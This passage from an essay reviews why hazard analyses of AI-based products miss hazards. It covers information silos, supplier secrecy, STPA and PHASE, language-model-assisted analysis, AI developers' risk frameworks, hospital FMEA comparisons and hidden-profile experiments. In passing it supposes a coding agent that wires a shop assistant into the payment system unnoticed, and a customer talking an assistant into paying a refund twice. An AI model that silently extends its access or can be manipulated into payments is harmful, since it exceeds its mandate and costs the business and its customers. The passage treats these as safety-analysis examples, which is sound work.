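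Testing the whole product might have exposed such gaps, but often nobody planned it. Several model teams considered their work finished once they had delivered an accurate model, and several product teams had no plan to test the combined system either. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how the product behaved in use, and the model team could not always see that data.

Nahar and colleagues also describe people who tried to share information and failed, though nobody involved had an obvious reason to hide anything. One participant said that data collectors did not always understand what the project needed, even after someone had described it to them. Another had given the same specification to several labelling companies, which disagreed widely about the labels.

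In other cases, a team could help but has other priorities. A participant who asked a data warehouse team for data found it "really hard to get resources" because the project's benefit to the business was difficult to measure. If the warehouse team had turned down a safety team in the same way, that would count as withholding information.

The study includes few managers and no dedicated data specialists, and for several organisations it relies on one person's account. Ten participants commented on a draft and broadly agreed with it. A shortage of people may explain some of the isolation. A practitioner quoted in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) worked with four machine-learning scientists for every software developer, which left the developers little time to help.

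### From a safety requirement to a labelled image

In the development of self-driving cars, a detail can disappear over several steps. A carmaker may require that the car never hit a pedestrian. Engineers then decide how accurately the perception system, which interprets the camera and sensor data, must detect people. Developers work out what training data would achieve that accuracy, somebody writes instructions for labelling the images, and annotators follow them.

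*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same interviews, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. One interviewee could estimate the accuracy a function needed, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depended on the developers' software. The developers had to translate the required accuracy into label requirements themselves, and with so many developers "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

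Small losses add up across hand-overs, even when nobody withholds information. For example, if each of four hand-overs preserves 90% of the details, only about 66% reach the end (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). The 90% figure is hypothetical, and real teams can go back and ask, but they will do so only if they notice that something is missing.

One interviewee had seen hundreds of annotators, at the far end of the chain, interpret the same specification differently, so that the same type of object was labeled one way in one image and another way in the next. A safety analyst who asks the perception team what counts as a pedestrian will hear the official definition, but the model has also learned from the annotators' differing interpretations.

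An analyst who wants to know why a dataset contains so few snowy roads may find that nobody chose the number. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning described how they choose training data. A requirement might call for images of roads without saying what kind of road, or for "varying weather conditions" without saying how much snow. Some teams chose data by habits that nobody had properly documented.

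### How supplier boundaries cut analysts off

Carmakers buy many of their components and much of their software from suppliers. An interviewee told Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues that a carmaker can normally see the details of a supplier's development only at on-site joint reviews, because those details are intellectual property. Another study, by Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, quotes an interviewee who had to treat a machine-learning model as a black box because the supplier would not explain it. When the car behaved incorrectly, the carmaker's engineers could not tell whether the model had misclassified an object or planned the wrong manoeuvre.

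The supplier's analysts have the opposite problem, since they know the component but not the car. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) asked 14 car-safety experts, with an average of 12 years' safety experience, about this in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*.

| What the experts said | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Carmakers and suppliers are not fully open with each other about technical matters | 12 |
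| The supplier of a subsystem does not receive the definition of the whole vehicle function | 12 |
| The supplier has information only about its own part | 11 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios, so their list of hazards is incomplete | 8 |

The last row is the closest these interview studies come to linking missing information with missing hazards, but it rests on experts' judgement. Nouri and colleagues did not compare hazard lists. They also wrote down the problems in advance and asked the experts to confirm them, mostly through yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which makes agreement more likely. All 14 experts worked in Sweden, as did most of the people in the other two automotive studies.

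A supplier that tries to carry out a full STPA has to guess about the parts of the system it isn't responsible for. In Nouri and colleagues' example, the control structure for a camera-based detection system has eight elements, and the supplier is responsible for two. Analyzing all eight takes about four times as much work as analyzing only the supplier's two, and a wrong guess about the other six can make the result wrong.

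Nouri and colleagues therefore propose that the carmaker analyse the whole vehicle and hand its safety requirements to the supplier, which then analyses only its own two elements. Eleven of the 14 experts preferred this version for suppliers. It makes the work manageable and protects trade secrets, but it relies on the carmaker's analysis of the whole vehicle. If the carmaker misses a hazard, the supplier receives no requirement about it and has little reason to look for it.

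Part of this evidence also supports the view that people hold details back, because suppliers choose to keep their designs secret. But mostly managers and lawyers make that choice. Even if the engineers at both companies were completely open with their own safety teams, each team would still be missing the other company's half of the information.

### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this general problem "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986. The term refers to the ways an organisation's structure, its routines for passing on information and its relations with regulators undermine people's attempts to understand what is going on. Structural secrecy can arise without anyone keeping a secret, because people in one department can't see what another is doing, managers receive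 summaries, and specialists use language that outsiders misread.

In Vaughan's account, the group responsible for a flawed part had come to share the belief that the risk was acceptable, and structural secrecy helped that belief persist. Vaughan was arguing against a version of the withholding view. The usual explanation, according to the fire-science network NRFSN's catalogue entry on the book, was that economic pressure led NASA's managers to withhold information about safety violations to keep launches on schedule.

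Even when a safety team receives a detail, it may come with the builders' opinion that it doesn't matter, and the team may not know enough to disagree. The team then lists the failure with a low score, or considers it and leaves it out.

Both views can also be true. PSNet's summary of the book (2005), written for people who work on patient safety, lists the division of knowledge into silos as a cause of the accident and adds that a tendency towards secrecy within the silos made it worse.

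In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan uses the same launch decision to question how far the threat of punishment can control organisations. Deterrence relies on people weighing the consequences before they break a rule, and it ignores how they came to see the situation as they do. By the same reasoning, a company's threat to dismiss any engineer who conceals a hazard would have no effect on the payments team in the refund example, because the team doesn't know that it has part of one.

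### Developers who build on other companies' models

Many companies now build AI products on models trained by others, so even ordinary software work is split between a supplier and a developer. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 such developers and surveyed 86. Poor documentation, meaning missing or incomplete safety records for models and datasets, tied with a shortage of staff as the biggest challenge, at 4.26 out of 5 each.

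Nearly all survey respondents (96%) rated safety risks in a model's original training data as very or extremely important to check. But only three of the 18 interviewees described examining what was in a dataset, and five described studying information about the model. Eight relied on the company behind the model to have followed good safety practice. That may be reasonable for a small firm that can't inspect the model, but it means a safety team that questions the firm's developers will learn their assumptions about the model, which they haven't checked.

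Gao and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through a paid online platform, and about half had built no more than five such products. More experienced developers might check more, but they would still depend on the model's maker for facts about its training. Unlike a carmaker, a small firm is unlikely to get a joint review.

### What engineers can tell a safety team about code they did not write

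The interviews by Nahar, Rismani and the automotive researchers date from 2023 or earlier, when people still wrote most of their own code. The interviews can't show what happens when AI agents write most of it, but engineers could plausibly then know less about their own systems.

An engineer who writes a function by hand learns which other systems it calls and which errors it ignores, but one who asks an agent to write it may read only a summary and the test results. For example, an engineer at the online shop might ask a coding agent to make the assistant more helpful when parcels are late, and the agent might connect it to the payment system. The tests pass and the engineer approves the change. If the safety team later asks whether the assistant can pay refunds, the engineer will confidently say no, unaware that it now can.

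One organisation that Nahar and colleagues studied lost knowledge about a model, and even the model itself, when employees left without documenting their work. Something similar can happen with agent-written code even if nobody leaves.

Engineers would still know what they asked for and why, which permissions they gave the agent, who uses the product, and what has gone wrong before. That is most of what an analyst needs to list the losses, and some of what goes into the loss scenarios. But engineers would become a less reliable source for the commands and connections in the control structure, so the safety team would have to check the code, the permission settings and the logs for those.

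This may make analyses more complete. Agents can leave detailed records of their instructions and changes, which people seldom do. A safety team could also have an agent search the code for every place where the product can move money, or draft the description of the entire system that the participant in Rismani and colleagues' study could not get from people. Checking the draft is the weak point, because the engineers who would once have spotted a mistake may no longer know the code well enough. The code also won't show whether somebody left out a spending limit on purpose or forgot it.

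### Gaps that goodwill would not close

The structural view predicts that many gaps will remain in hazard analyses even at a company where engineers respect the safety team and don't fear blame. If gaps arose mainly because engineers held details back, that company's analyses should be nearly complete. The structural view also predicts that gaps will cluster where one team's work meets another's, and will often involve dull details, such as the format of an input, rather than embarrassing ones. Interviewing engineers one at a time should therefore recover few of the hazards that depend on several teams' knowledge.

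None of these studies measured trust, so the main prediction is untested. Some cases are suggestive, such as the data collectors who did not understand what a colleague had tried to explain to them. Nahar and colleagues also describe a team of eight whose members had roughly equal influence, yet the only data scientist felt isolated. A proper test would survey trust in several teams, then count the system details that appear in each team's code and logs but not in its hazard analysis. If the most trusting teams had almost no gaps, that would be evidence against the structural view.

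Someone who favours the withholding view could object that companies choose their structure. Managers decide to make reviews optional, to accept a supplier's black box, and not to pay anyone to describe the whole system. Ignorance can also protect them from blame. Even the fragmented, inconsistent safety records in Wang and colleagues' study partly reflect what managers were willing to pay for.

The objection is fair, and it means the structural view excuses people less than it first appears to. But it moves the decision from engineers to the people above them. An engineer who decides to tell the safety team everything still knows only one part of the system, and can't require a review or open a supplier's files.

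## The view that the method of analysis matters more

An analyst who doesn't know what to ask can miss a hazard even when engineers are willing to talk and somebody in the company knows the answer. On this view, analyses are incomplete mainly because analysts lack a good method, and a structured set of questions would draw out details that engineers wouldn't think to volunteer.

In the refund example, an analyst without a method might ask the engineers whether the assistant has any safety problems, and they might honestly say no. An analyst using STPA would ask them to list every command the assistant can give and what each one changes. An engineer who had never thought of refunds as a safety matter would probably still mention them, because the question is about what the software does, not whether it is dangerous.

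If this view is right, the problem is fairly easy to fix, since a company can adopt a method faster than it can rebuild trust or reorganise its teams. But most of the evidence comes from researchers who applied a method to an AI system and obtained a long list of hazards. They rarely checked whether equally well-informed people would have found the same hazards without the method.

### How PHASE adapts STPA to AI

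*From Silos to Systems* presents the most detailed adaptation of STPA to AI, a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but changes what analysts look for in each.

In PHASE, analysts listing losses consider poor performance and social harms, such as lost privacy, as well as deaths and injuries. They then draw the system's boundary around a stage of development or use, such as preparing the training data, rather than around the model. They do this because developers can choose the data and the design but can't directly control what a model learns.

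The same component can have different roles in the control structure. One system in the study warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the software in effect controls the doctors and belongs above them in the diagram. An engineer could describe the software perfectly and leave this out, because it depends on hospital policy.

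The prompts for unsafe control actions needed little change, though the researchers found that whether an action was unsafe often depended on its social setting rather than its timing. They added loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do before anyone adjusts the safeguards.

The researchers developed PHASE by applying STPA to three systems.

| System | Where the information came from | One problem the analysis found |
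|---|---|---|
| A sepsis warning for premature babies, based on linear regression (Netherlands) | A published paper and conversations with people who built the system | A doctor who doesn't understand the alarm makes the wrong diagnosis |
| Automatic insulin dosing, based on reinforcement learning (Canada) | Regular meetings over several months with two researchers in the field | A faulty glucose monitor misleads the software, which sets the wrong dose |
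| Image generators that film-makers use for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Safety reviewers deliver their requirements late, so the product team launches with outdated filters |

For the image generators, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of three stages (data preparation, product integration and use) and found 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, many of which arose between teams. In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable but miss that a baby could still come to harm if a doctor misread the alarm or trusted it too much.

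### How well the researchers tested it

The lead author compared the hazards with published research and asked experts about them, and the co-authors reviewed each analysis. Students on a graduate course then tried the guideline, and the researchers revised it in response. These checks suggest that the hazards are plausible and that newcomers can follow the steps, but they don't measure completeness. No second team analysed the same systems without PHASE, so nobody can tell how many of the hazards were found because of the method and how many because a capable analyst spent months with the right people.

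The researchers chose the systems partly because they could work closely with the development teams, so they tried the method where information was unusually easy to get. The guideline also requires analysts to have, or be able to gain, a "global understanding" of how the system works and who builds it. The research scientist in Rismani and colleagues' interviews could not get people to write down similar information.

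PHASE also tells analysts to choose the boundary partly according to how much information they have. This is practical, but it could hide a gap. An analyst who knows nothing about the shop's payment system could leave it outside the boundary and produce a list that looks complete for everything inside.

The image-generator case is better evidence that a method can make up for missing details. The researchers assumed a typical product with two filters, one for the user's text and one for the finished image, instead of studying one company's product, and still found plausible problems. A company could use such a list as questions about its own product, though it would have to find out which of the problems it has.

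Analysts using PHASE can also treat poor information sharing as a cause of hazards. In one loss scenario, the product team "withholds contextual information" until late in the process, so the responsible-AI team can't tailor its safeguards. In another, the responsible-AI team has too many reviews to finish on time. An analysis that includes the safety team in the control structure might reveal, for example, that nobody has to tell the reviewers when a product changes.

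### Language models as analysts

STPA takes time and skill that many software teams don't have. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that a language model do much of the work while people make the important decisions. Its example is a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the app and asked who might be affected. They used its suggestions to identify 20 groups, including local businesses and the organisations that look after trails, and then listed 145 losses for these groups and 1,159 hazards for the losses. Going through all the losses with the model took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then helped merge similar hazards, under human supervision, until 50 remained.

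Hong and colleagues say that without a systematic analysis they would not have thought of some of these entries, such as the app recommending a trail in an ecologically sensitive area or in hazardous conditions. Other entries were weaker. "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing feature, and it's a stretch to call that a dangerous state.

The model also generated 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard, and the researchers chose three hazards to pursue. When they analysed their new safeguards, they noticed that nothing in their plan ensured that anyone would look at the monitoring dashboard. They added automatic alerts and a process for reducing false alarms, and made one person responsible for checking in with the operator every month.

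A language model produces ideas so easily that the hard part becomes choosing among them. PHASE suggests starting with two to six hazards per boundary, few enough for an analyst to think about properly. Someone who has to reduce 1,159 to 50 could easily merge a serious hazard into a trivial one. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, and that those without safety training may produce a more superficial analysis.

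The model also depends on what people tell it. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure before the model proposes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. An engineer then reviews these and adds to them. This saves a lot of work, because a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. But if the engineers leave one control action off the diagram, the analysis misses up to four unsafe control actions and 16 loss scenarios, however good the model is.

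A language model can guess, though. Customer-service assistants often handle refunds, so a model that reads about an assistant's order-lookup tool might suggest asking the engineers whether the assistant also handles refunds, which they could answer in a few seconds. Both studies used GPT-4o, and today's models are far more capable, so their guesses should be better. A model with access to the code and permission settings might not need to guess at all.

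### What professionals leave out when nobody prompts them

If analysts miss things because they lack a method, people without one should repeatedly overlook the same topics. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence of this in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*. They interviewed 12 professionals at ten Dutch public organisations that use or supervise machine learning, and compared the answers with Leveson's ideas about system safety.

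The interviewees talked about biased data, unclear responsibilities and managers who didn't understand the technology. Delfos and colleagues found that four other topics were missing or underdeveloped: explicit safety goals and limits, designs that address wider organisational and social causes, a structure showing who controls what, and the tendency of systems to become riskier over time. Using STPA would have led the interviewees to consider at least two of these, since it begins with losses and then requires a control structure.

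The evidence is suggestive at best. The interviewers asked broadly about risks and ways to reduce them, and people can deal with a topic at work without mentioning it in an interview. Delfos and colleagues also started from the hypothesis that systems theory describes machine learning best, and took most of their initial categories from that theory.

One of their cases supports the structural view instead. A citizen kept receiving wrong decisions from the government. When everyone involved met, they discovered that the organisation receiving some of the data interpreted it differently from the one that had issued it. A good method might have included a question about what the data meant, but somebody would still have had to ask both organisations.

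### What AI developers publish about finding hazards

Leading AI developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks, which give some idea of how they look for hazards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes using "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks, but the passage doesn't name a method such as FMEA or STPA. It describes an overall assessment that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, outside experts and governments. The result is four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

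The framework is about severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) describes an older document, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as the foundation of its approach. The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on three areas of capability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk has to meet five criteria, one of which is that it is measurable. OpenAI puts dangers it understands less well into separate research categories.

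Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the policy establishes how the company identifies and evaluates risks. Its first risk report under the policy's third version concentrates on what it calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The company's public summaries of its revisions up to May 2026 mostly cover thresholds, reports and outside review. They don't mention a method of hazard analysis, though a list of revisions wouldn't necessarily do so. When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it described working out how a model could cause severe harm and then which capabilities the model would need to do so.

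Starting from a few catastrophes is a sensible way to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for, and it resembles the first step of STPA. But it won't reveal that a particular product can pay refunds, because it doesn't involve going through the product's commands one by one. The companies may review commands internally without publishing the results, and these documents are meant for rarer and much worse outcomes.

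### Does formal safety work change anything?

Some safety researchers doubt that better analyses would help much. Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues question whether formal safety work changes designs at all. An organisation can hold the workshops, fill in the tables and file the report while its engineers build what they had already planned. If this is usual, a more complete list of hazards would improve the report without changing the product.

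Some of Delfos and colleagues' interviewees also worried about checklists. One said that because of them, "people stop thinking" about safety. Leveson warns of the same problem, a "paperwork culture" in which people put their effort into explaining on paper that a system is safe. So a structured method can make an analysis less complete if people treat its prompts as boxes to tick. For example, an analyst who has four answers for every command may stop looking for commands they missed.

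The studies of AI do little to answer this criticism. *From Silos to Systems* doesn't report that any team changed its system because of the analysis. Hong and colleagues did improve a design, but it was their own, for an example app. Their work shows that an analysis can change the mind of someone who is free to act on it, but a product team close to launch may not have that freedom.

### Details that nobody has yet

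Another group of sceptics argues that the most important details about a trained model may not exist yet when the analysts ask for them. An engineer can look up whether the assistant has permission to pay refunds, but not whether a customer will find a story that persuades it to pay the same refund twice, because that depends on what the model has learned and on what customers try. These sceptics conclude that testing and monitoring have to provide the information that engineers can't give in interviews.

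AI companies' documents support this view. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model as a lower bound on what it can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. In a 2024 review of its own testing, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. When the developer is unsure, a safety team won't get a definite answer by asking more carefully.

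Testing also has limits. Suppose the shop runs 300 test conversations and sees no wrong refunds. It can then be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/300, or 1%, by a standard statistical rule. At 10,000 conversations a day, there could still be up to 100 wrong refunds daily. The calculation also holds only if real customers behave like the test customers, and fraudsters won't.

Hazard analysis is still necessary despite the sceptics' argument, because testers have to know what to test. If nobody has told them about the refund function, they will check whether the assistant gives correct information about orders but never try to persuade it to pay a refund it shouldn't. Although the engineers can't say how often the assistant would pay the wrong person, they can tell the safety team that it's able to pay. The team can then list the hazard, ask for tests and have someone watch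 the payments after launch.

### Which gaps a better method can close

A method helps most when engineers are willing to answer but haven't thought to mention something. It helps less when the answer depends on another team's cooperation, on honesty or on facts that nobody has.

| Why the detail is missing | What a better method can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought to mention it | Ask for every command, permission and data source | Find functions that nobody in the room knows about |
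| Someone is withholding it | Compare the answers of people on both sides of a connection | Make anyone tell the truth |
| It is scattered across teams | Show which connections nobody has explained | Give the analyst access to another team or a supplier |
| It arrives too late | Start from a rough diagram before the design is fixed | Move the launch date |
| It is out of date | Record which assumptions each hazard depends on | Report the change when it happens |
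| It is too general | Require a specific command and situation | Guarantee that the engineer knows the specifics |
| Nobody knows it yet | Show what to test and monitor | Predict the result |

Withholding is the hardest of these for a method to deal with. One of Delfos and colleagues' interviewees described organisations taking every possible measure to avoid complying with a requirement to be open. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, similarly says that published risk reports still largely rely on what the company reports about itself. A detailed method does make a false answer harder to keep up. If the assistant's engineers leave out refunds, the payments team may still name the assistant when an analyst asks which systems can send it instructions. But this works only if the analyst talks to both teams.

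For the same reason, STPA probably needs more cooperation between teams than FMEA does. A team can produce a useful FMEA table for its own component, although a good FMEA also involves people from other disciplines. An STPA diagram consists largely of connections, and the people at both ends may need to explain each one. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured result. If it's correct, the companies with the most to gain from STPA will also find it hardest to carry out, because their teams share little information.

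## Experiments on whether shared information makes hazard lists more complete

On both the withholding view and the structural view, hazards are missing because details are missing, so analysts who learn more about a system should list more of its hazards. If method matters more, extra details should help little until the analysts also have a good set of questions. Researchers could test these predictions by giving matched teams the same method and different amounts of information, but nobody appears to have done so for an AI system. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, laboratory experiments on group decisions and, more recently, tests of language models.

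### Three ways to estimate completeness

Since nobody knows how many hazards a system really has, researchers can only estimate completeness. One way is to compare a team's analysis with a reference list drawn up by experts. If the experts list 50 hazards and the team finds 35 of them, the team scores 70%. The score depends on what the experts know, so a team gets no credit for finding a hazard the experts missed.

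Another way to measure completeness is to wait for incidents and check how many came from hazards on the list. Incidents are evidence of real hazards, but a rare hazard may cause none for years, staff don't report every incident, and safeguards based on a good analysis prevent some of the incidents that would have confirmed it.

The third way, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later see how many of a second catch carry a mark. With hazards, two teams analyse the same system separately, and the formula is:

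estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap

Suppose one team lists 30 hazards, another lists 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all hazards, then its 24 are 40% of the total, so the total is 60, which matches the formula (30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60). Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, or 70% of the estimated 60, which leaves 18 that neither team found.

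This method works only if the teams' chances of finding a hazard are independent, and they aren't when both teams lack the same detail. Suppose the engineers told neither team that the shop's assistant can pay refunds, and 20 more hazards depend on that function. Neither team can list those hazards, so the lists and their overlap don't change. The estimate is still 60, but it covers only the system the engineers described. The real total is 80, so the teams have found 53% of the hazards, not 70%.

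In the extreme case, two teams with the same faulty description write identical lists of 30 hazards, and the formula gives a completeness of 100%. Close agreement between analysts is therefore weak evidence of a complete list unless they got their information separately. The formula can also underestimate completeness. If one team consists of security specialists and the other of customer-service staff, their lists may hardly overlap even though together they cover most of the hazards, and the estimated total number of hazards will be too high.

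Somebody also has to decide which entries describe the same hazard. One team may write "refund goes to the wrong card" and the other "payment reaches the wrong customer". If a strict judge finds nine matches between the lists of 30 and 24, the estimated total is 80 hazards, but if a lenient judge finds 15, the estimate falls to 48.

### Two hospital teams and one process

In 2009 Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber had two teams from the same English hospital trust each carry out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need regular blood tests. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams had the same start and end points for the process, and the organisers stayed out of the discussions.

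In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), two teams each listed 50 failures, but only 17, about a third of each list, were common to both. Shebl did not apply capture-recapture, but the formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147 failures. The two teams' 83 different failures would be 56% of that total, and one team's 50 would be 34%. Failures aren't quite hazards, so these hospital studies measure the completeness of hazard lists only loosely.

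Missing information about the process can't explain much of the difference, because the teams drew similar maps of it, and the main steps matched what Shebl saw while following pharmacists around the wards for two weeks. The maps differed slightly, which Shebl tentatively links to who was present. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews. This fits the structural view that a team is more likely to pay attention to a part of the system if someone who works on it is present.

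The results also suggest that using the same method doesn't make up for differences between people. Both teams used FMEA with the same rules, but they disagreed about most of the failures and about which ones to prioritize. For the 17 failures they shared, one team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, and no failure was in both teams' top five. Supporters of STPA could blame weaknesses in FMEA, and they may be right, but the AI studies of STPA described earlier didn't have a second team, so they can't show that STPA gives more consistent results.

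*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* then compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. The other nine were of types that neither team had listed. Two involved prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a drip instead of an injection into a muscle, and seven involved missed doses, the most commonly reported problem.

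The capture-recapture estimate of 147 is thus probably too low, because it can't account for a failure that both teams tended to overlook. The 59% score also depends heavily on a single failure, which caused seven of the nine unpredicted incidents. One extra row in the table for that failure would have raised the score to 20 out of 22, or 91%. With so few incidents, knowing which failure the table missed is more informative than the percentage.

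The trust's own database contained reports of the missed doses, but the teams relied on their members' experience. The researchers conclude that such teams probably need other sources as well. They also asked 56 other staff to review the finished analysis. Only three replied, but one, a consultant, immediately noticed that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.

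### What a shared diagram leaves out

Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran a similar comparison (*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, 2014) at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked on the same day with the same facilitators. One used a health-care version of FMEA for six hours and found 72 risks. The other spent two hours on structured "what if" questions and found 61. Each team found roughly a third of the other's risks, and none of the FMEA team's 12 most serious risks fully matched one on the other list.

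Potts and colleagues estimated a total of 190 risks, using a version of the capture-recapture formula suited to small samples. The two teams' combined list would then be about 58% complete. They counted each partial match as half a match, which strongly affects the results. The same formula gives about 258 risks and 45% completeness if only full matches count, and about 150 risks and 69% completeness if partial matches count in full.

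The teams differed in their members, method and time, so the study can't show which of these made the lists different. The risks missing from both lists are more informative. Earlier investigations of incidents at the service had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between it and other services, such as their family doctor, and both teams largely missed these. They had worked from the same diagram, which covered only the tasks under the service's direct control. The FMEA team raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but left it off the final list because it did not fit the steps on the diagram.

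An earlier experiment at the same service comes closest to testing how the description of a system affects what people notice. In *Does the process map influence the outcome of quality improvement work?*, Colligan, Anderson and colleagues (2010) first asked five pharmacists and two administrators what worried them about safety and quality. They then showed each person two diagrams of the service, a flow diagram with the steps in sequence and a hierarchical diagram with the same steps grouped by goal. They varied the order of the diagrams and asked each person to circle the parts that worried them.

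| Type of concern | Asked without a diagram | Flow diagram | Hierarchical diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical work | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Administration | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Coordination with other services | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 11 |

The staff knew about problems with other services and mentioned them when the interviewer asked an open question. When they were given a diagram, they stopped mentioning these problems, because neither diagram showed other services for them to circle. Four years later, Potts and colleagues studied different teams, who worked from the hierarchical diagram and also missed problems with other services.

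The study had only seven participants, who always answered the open question first and may not have wanted to repeat themselves. Still, it suggests that an incomplete description can keep people from mentioning hazards they know about and would willingly share. It also complicates the case for structured methods, since a diagram that prompts people to think about each step can draw their attention away from anything the diagram leaves out.

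### Colleagues who review a ready-made list

An organisation can ask one person to draft the list and others to correct it, instead of having two teams start from nothing. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes how a British cancer centre did this for lung cancer radiotherapy. Gilmore, a physicist, drafted a list of 34 failure modes from old risk assessments and personal knowledge. The rest of the team, which included oncologists and radiographers, scored these separately and suggested others. At a two-hour meeting they removed two and added four, which left 36.

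The four added failures make up 11% of the final list, a modest gain from bringing the professions together. Perhaps the draft was already good, or perhaps people who receive a finished-looking list focus on its contents and would have come up with more failures if they had started with a blank page. The study had no group that started with a blank page. The discussion was much more useful for scoring, since members differed by more than five points out of ten on at least one score for half of the original 34 failures.

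Gilmore and Rowbottom also compared the list with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. The list had predicted 25 of them (66%). It concentrated on planning and delivering the radiation, and nine of the 13 incidents it missed were delays or problems with appointment times. None of the 13 seems to have involved closely guarded information.

Two American cancer centres took the joint approach further when they analysed a machine that irradiates the whole body. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021) report that physicists, oncologists and radiation therapists from both centres drew up a single list of 87 failure modes and sent it to the machine's manufacturer for additions. Then 13 people rated the failures separately.

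Because the professions made the list together, the study can't show how many failures each would have found alone. It does show that they understood the list unevenly. Only 46 of the 87 failures got complete ratings from everyone. The physicists as a group rated 86, while some oncologists and therapists left blanks because they couldn't judge a failure accurately. A shared list can therefore contain hazards that some of the team don't understand well enough to discuss. The oncologists' and therapists' risk scores were also much closer to each other than to the physicists' scores. The two centres had only six failures in common among their top twenties, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in how the centres operate.

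### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

Psychologists have tested the effect of scattered information more directly in hidden-profile experiments. They give some facts to every member of a group and each of the other facts to only one member, and no one has a reason to keep anything secret. The shared facts point to the wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining the facts that members hold separately.

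Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first of these experiments in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters split the facts among members, fewer than a quarter did. The students spent most of their discussions on what they all already knew.

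Later experiments have mostly confirmed this. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups also mentioned far more of the facts that every member knew than of the facts that only some knew. The difference was about two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology research.

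A broader meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch (2009) covered 72 studies and about 4,800 groups. It found a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link was stronger when researchers measured how much members shared facts that others lacked than when they measured how openly the team talked in general, which can include repeating what everyone already knows.

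The refund assistant is a hidden profile, since its hazard appears only when someone combines what three teams know. These experiments are the best evidence for the structural view's claim that goodwill isn't enough. But the students chose from a few options, one of which was correct, and knew when they had finished, whereas hazard analysts write an open-ended list and never find out whether it is complete. The size of the effect may be quite different for analysts, and no hidden-profile experiment described here counted hazards.

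### Language models that have the description in front of them

When a language model does the hazard analysis, researchers can control exactly what information the analyst gets about the system. The model works from a written description and can't consult colleagues unless someone gives it access to them. If it misses a hazard that follows from the description, the cause isn't missing information.

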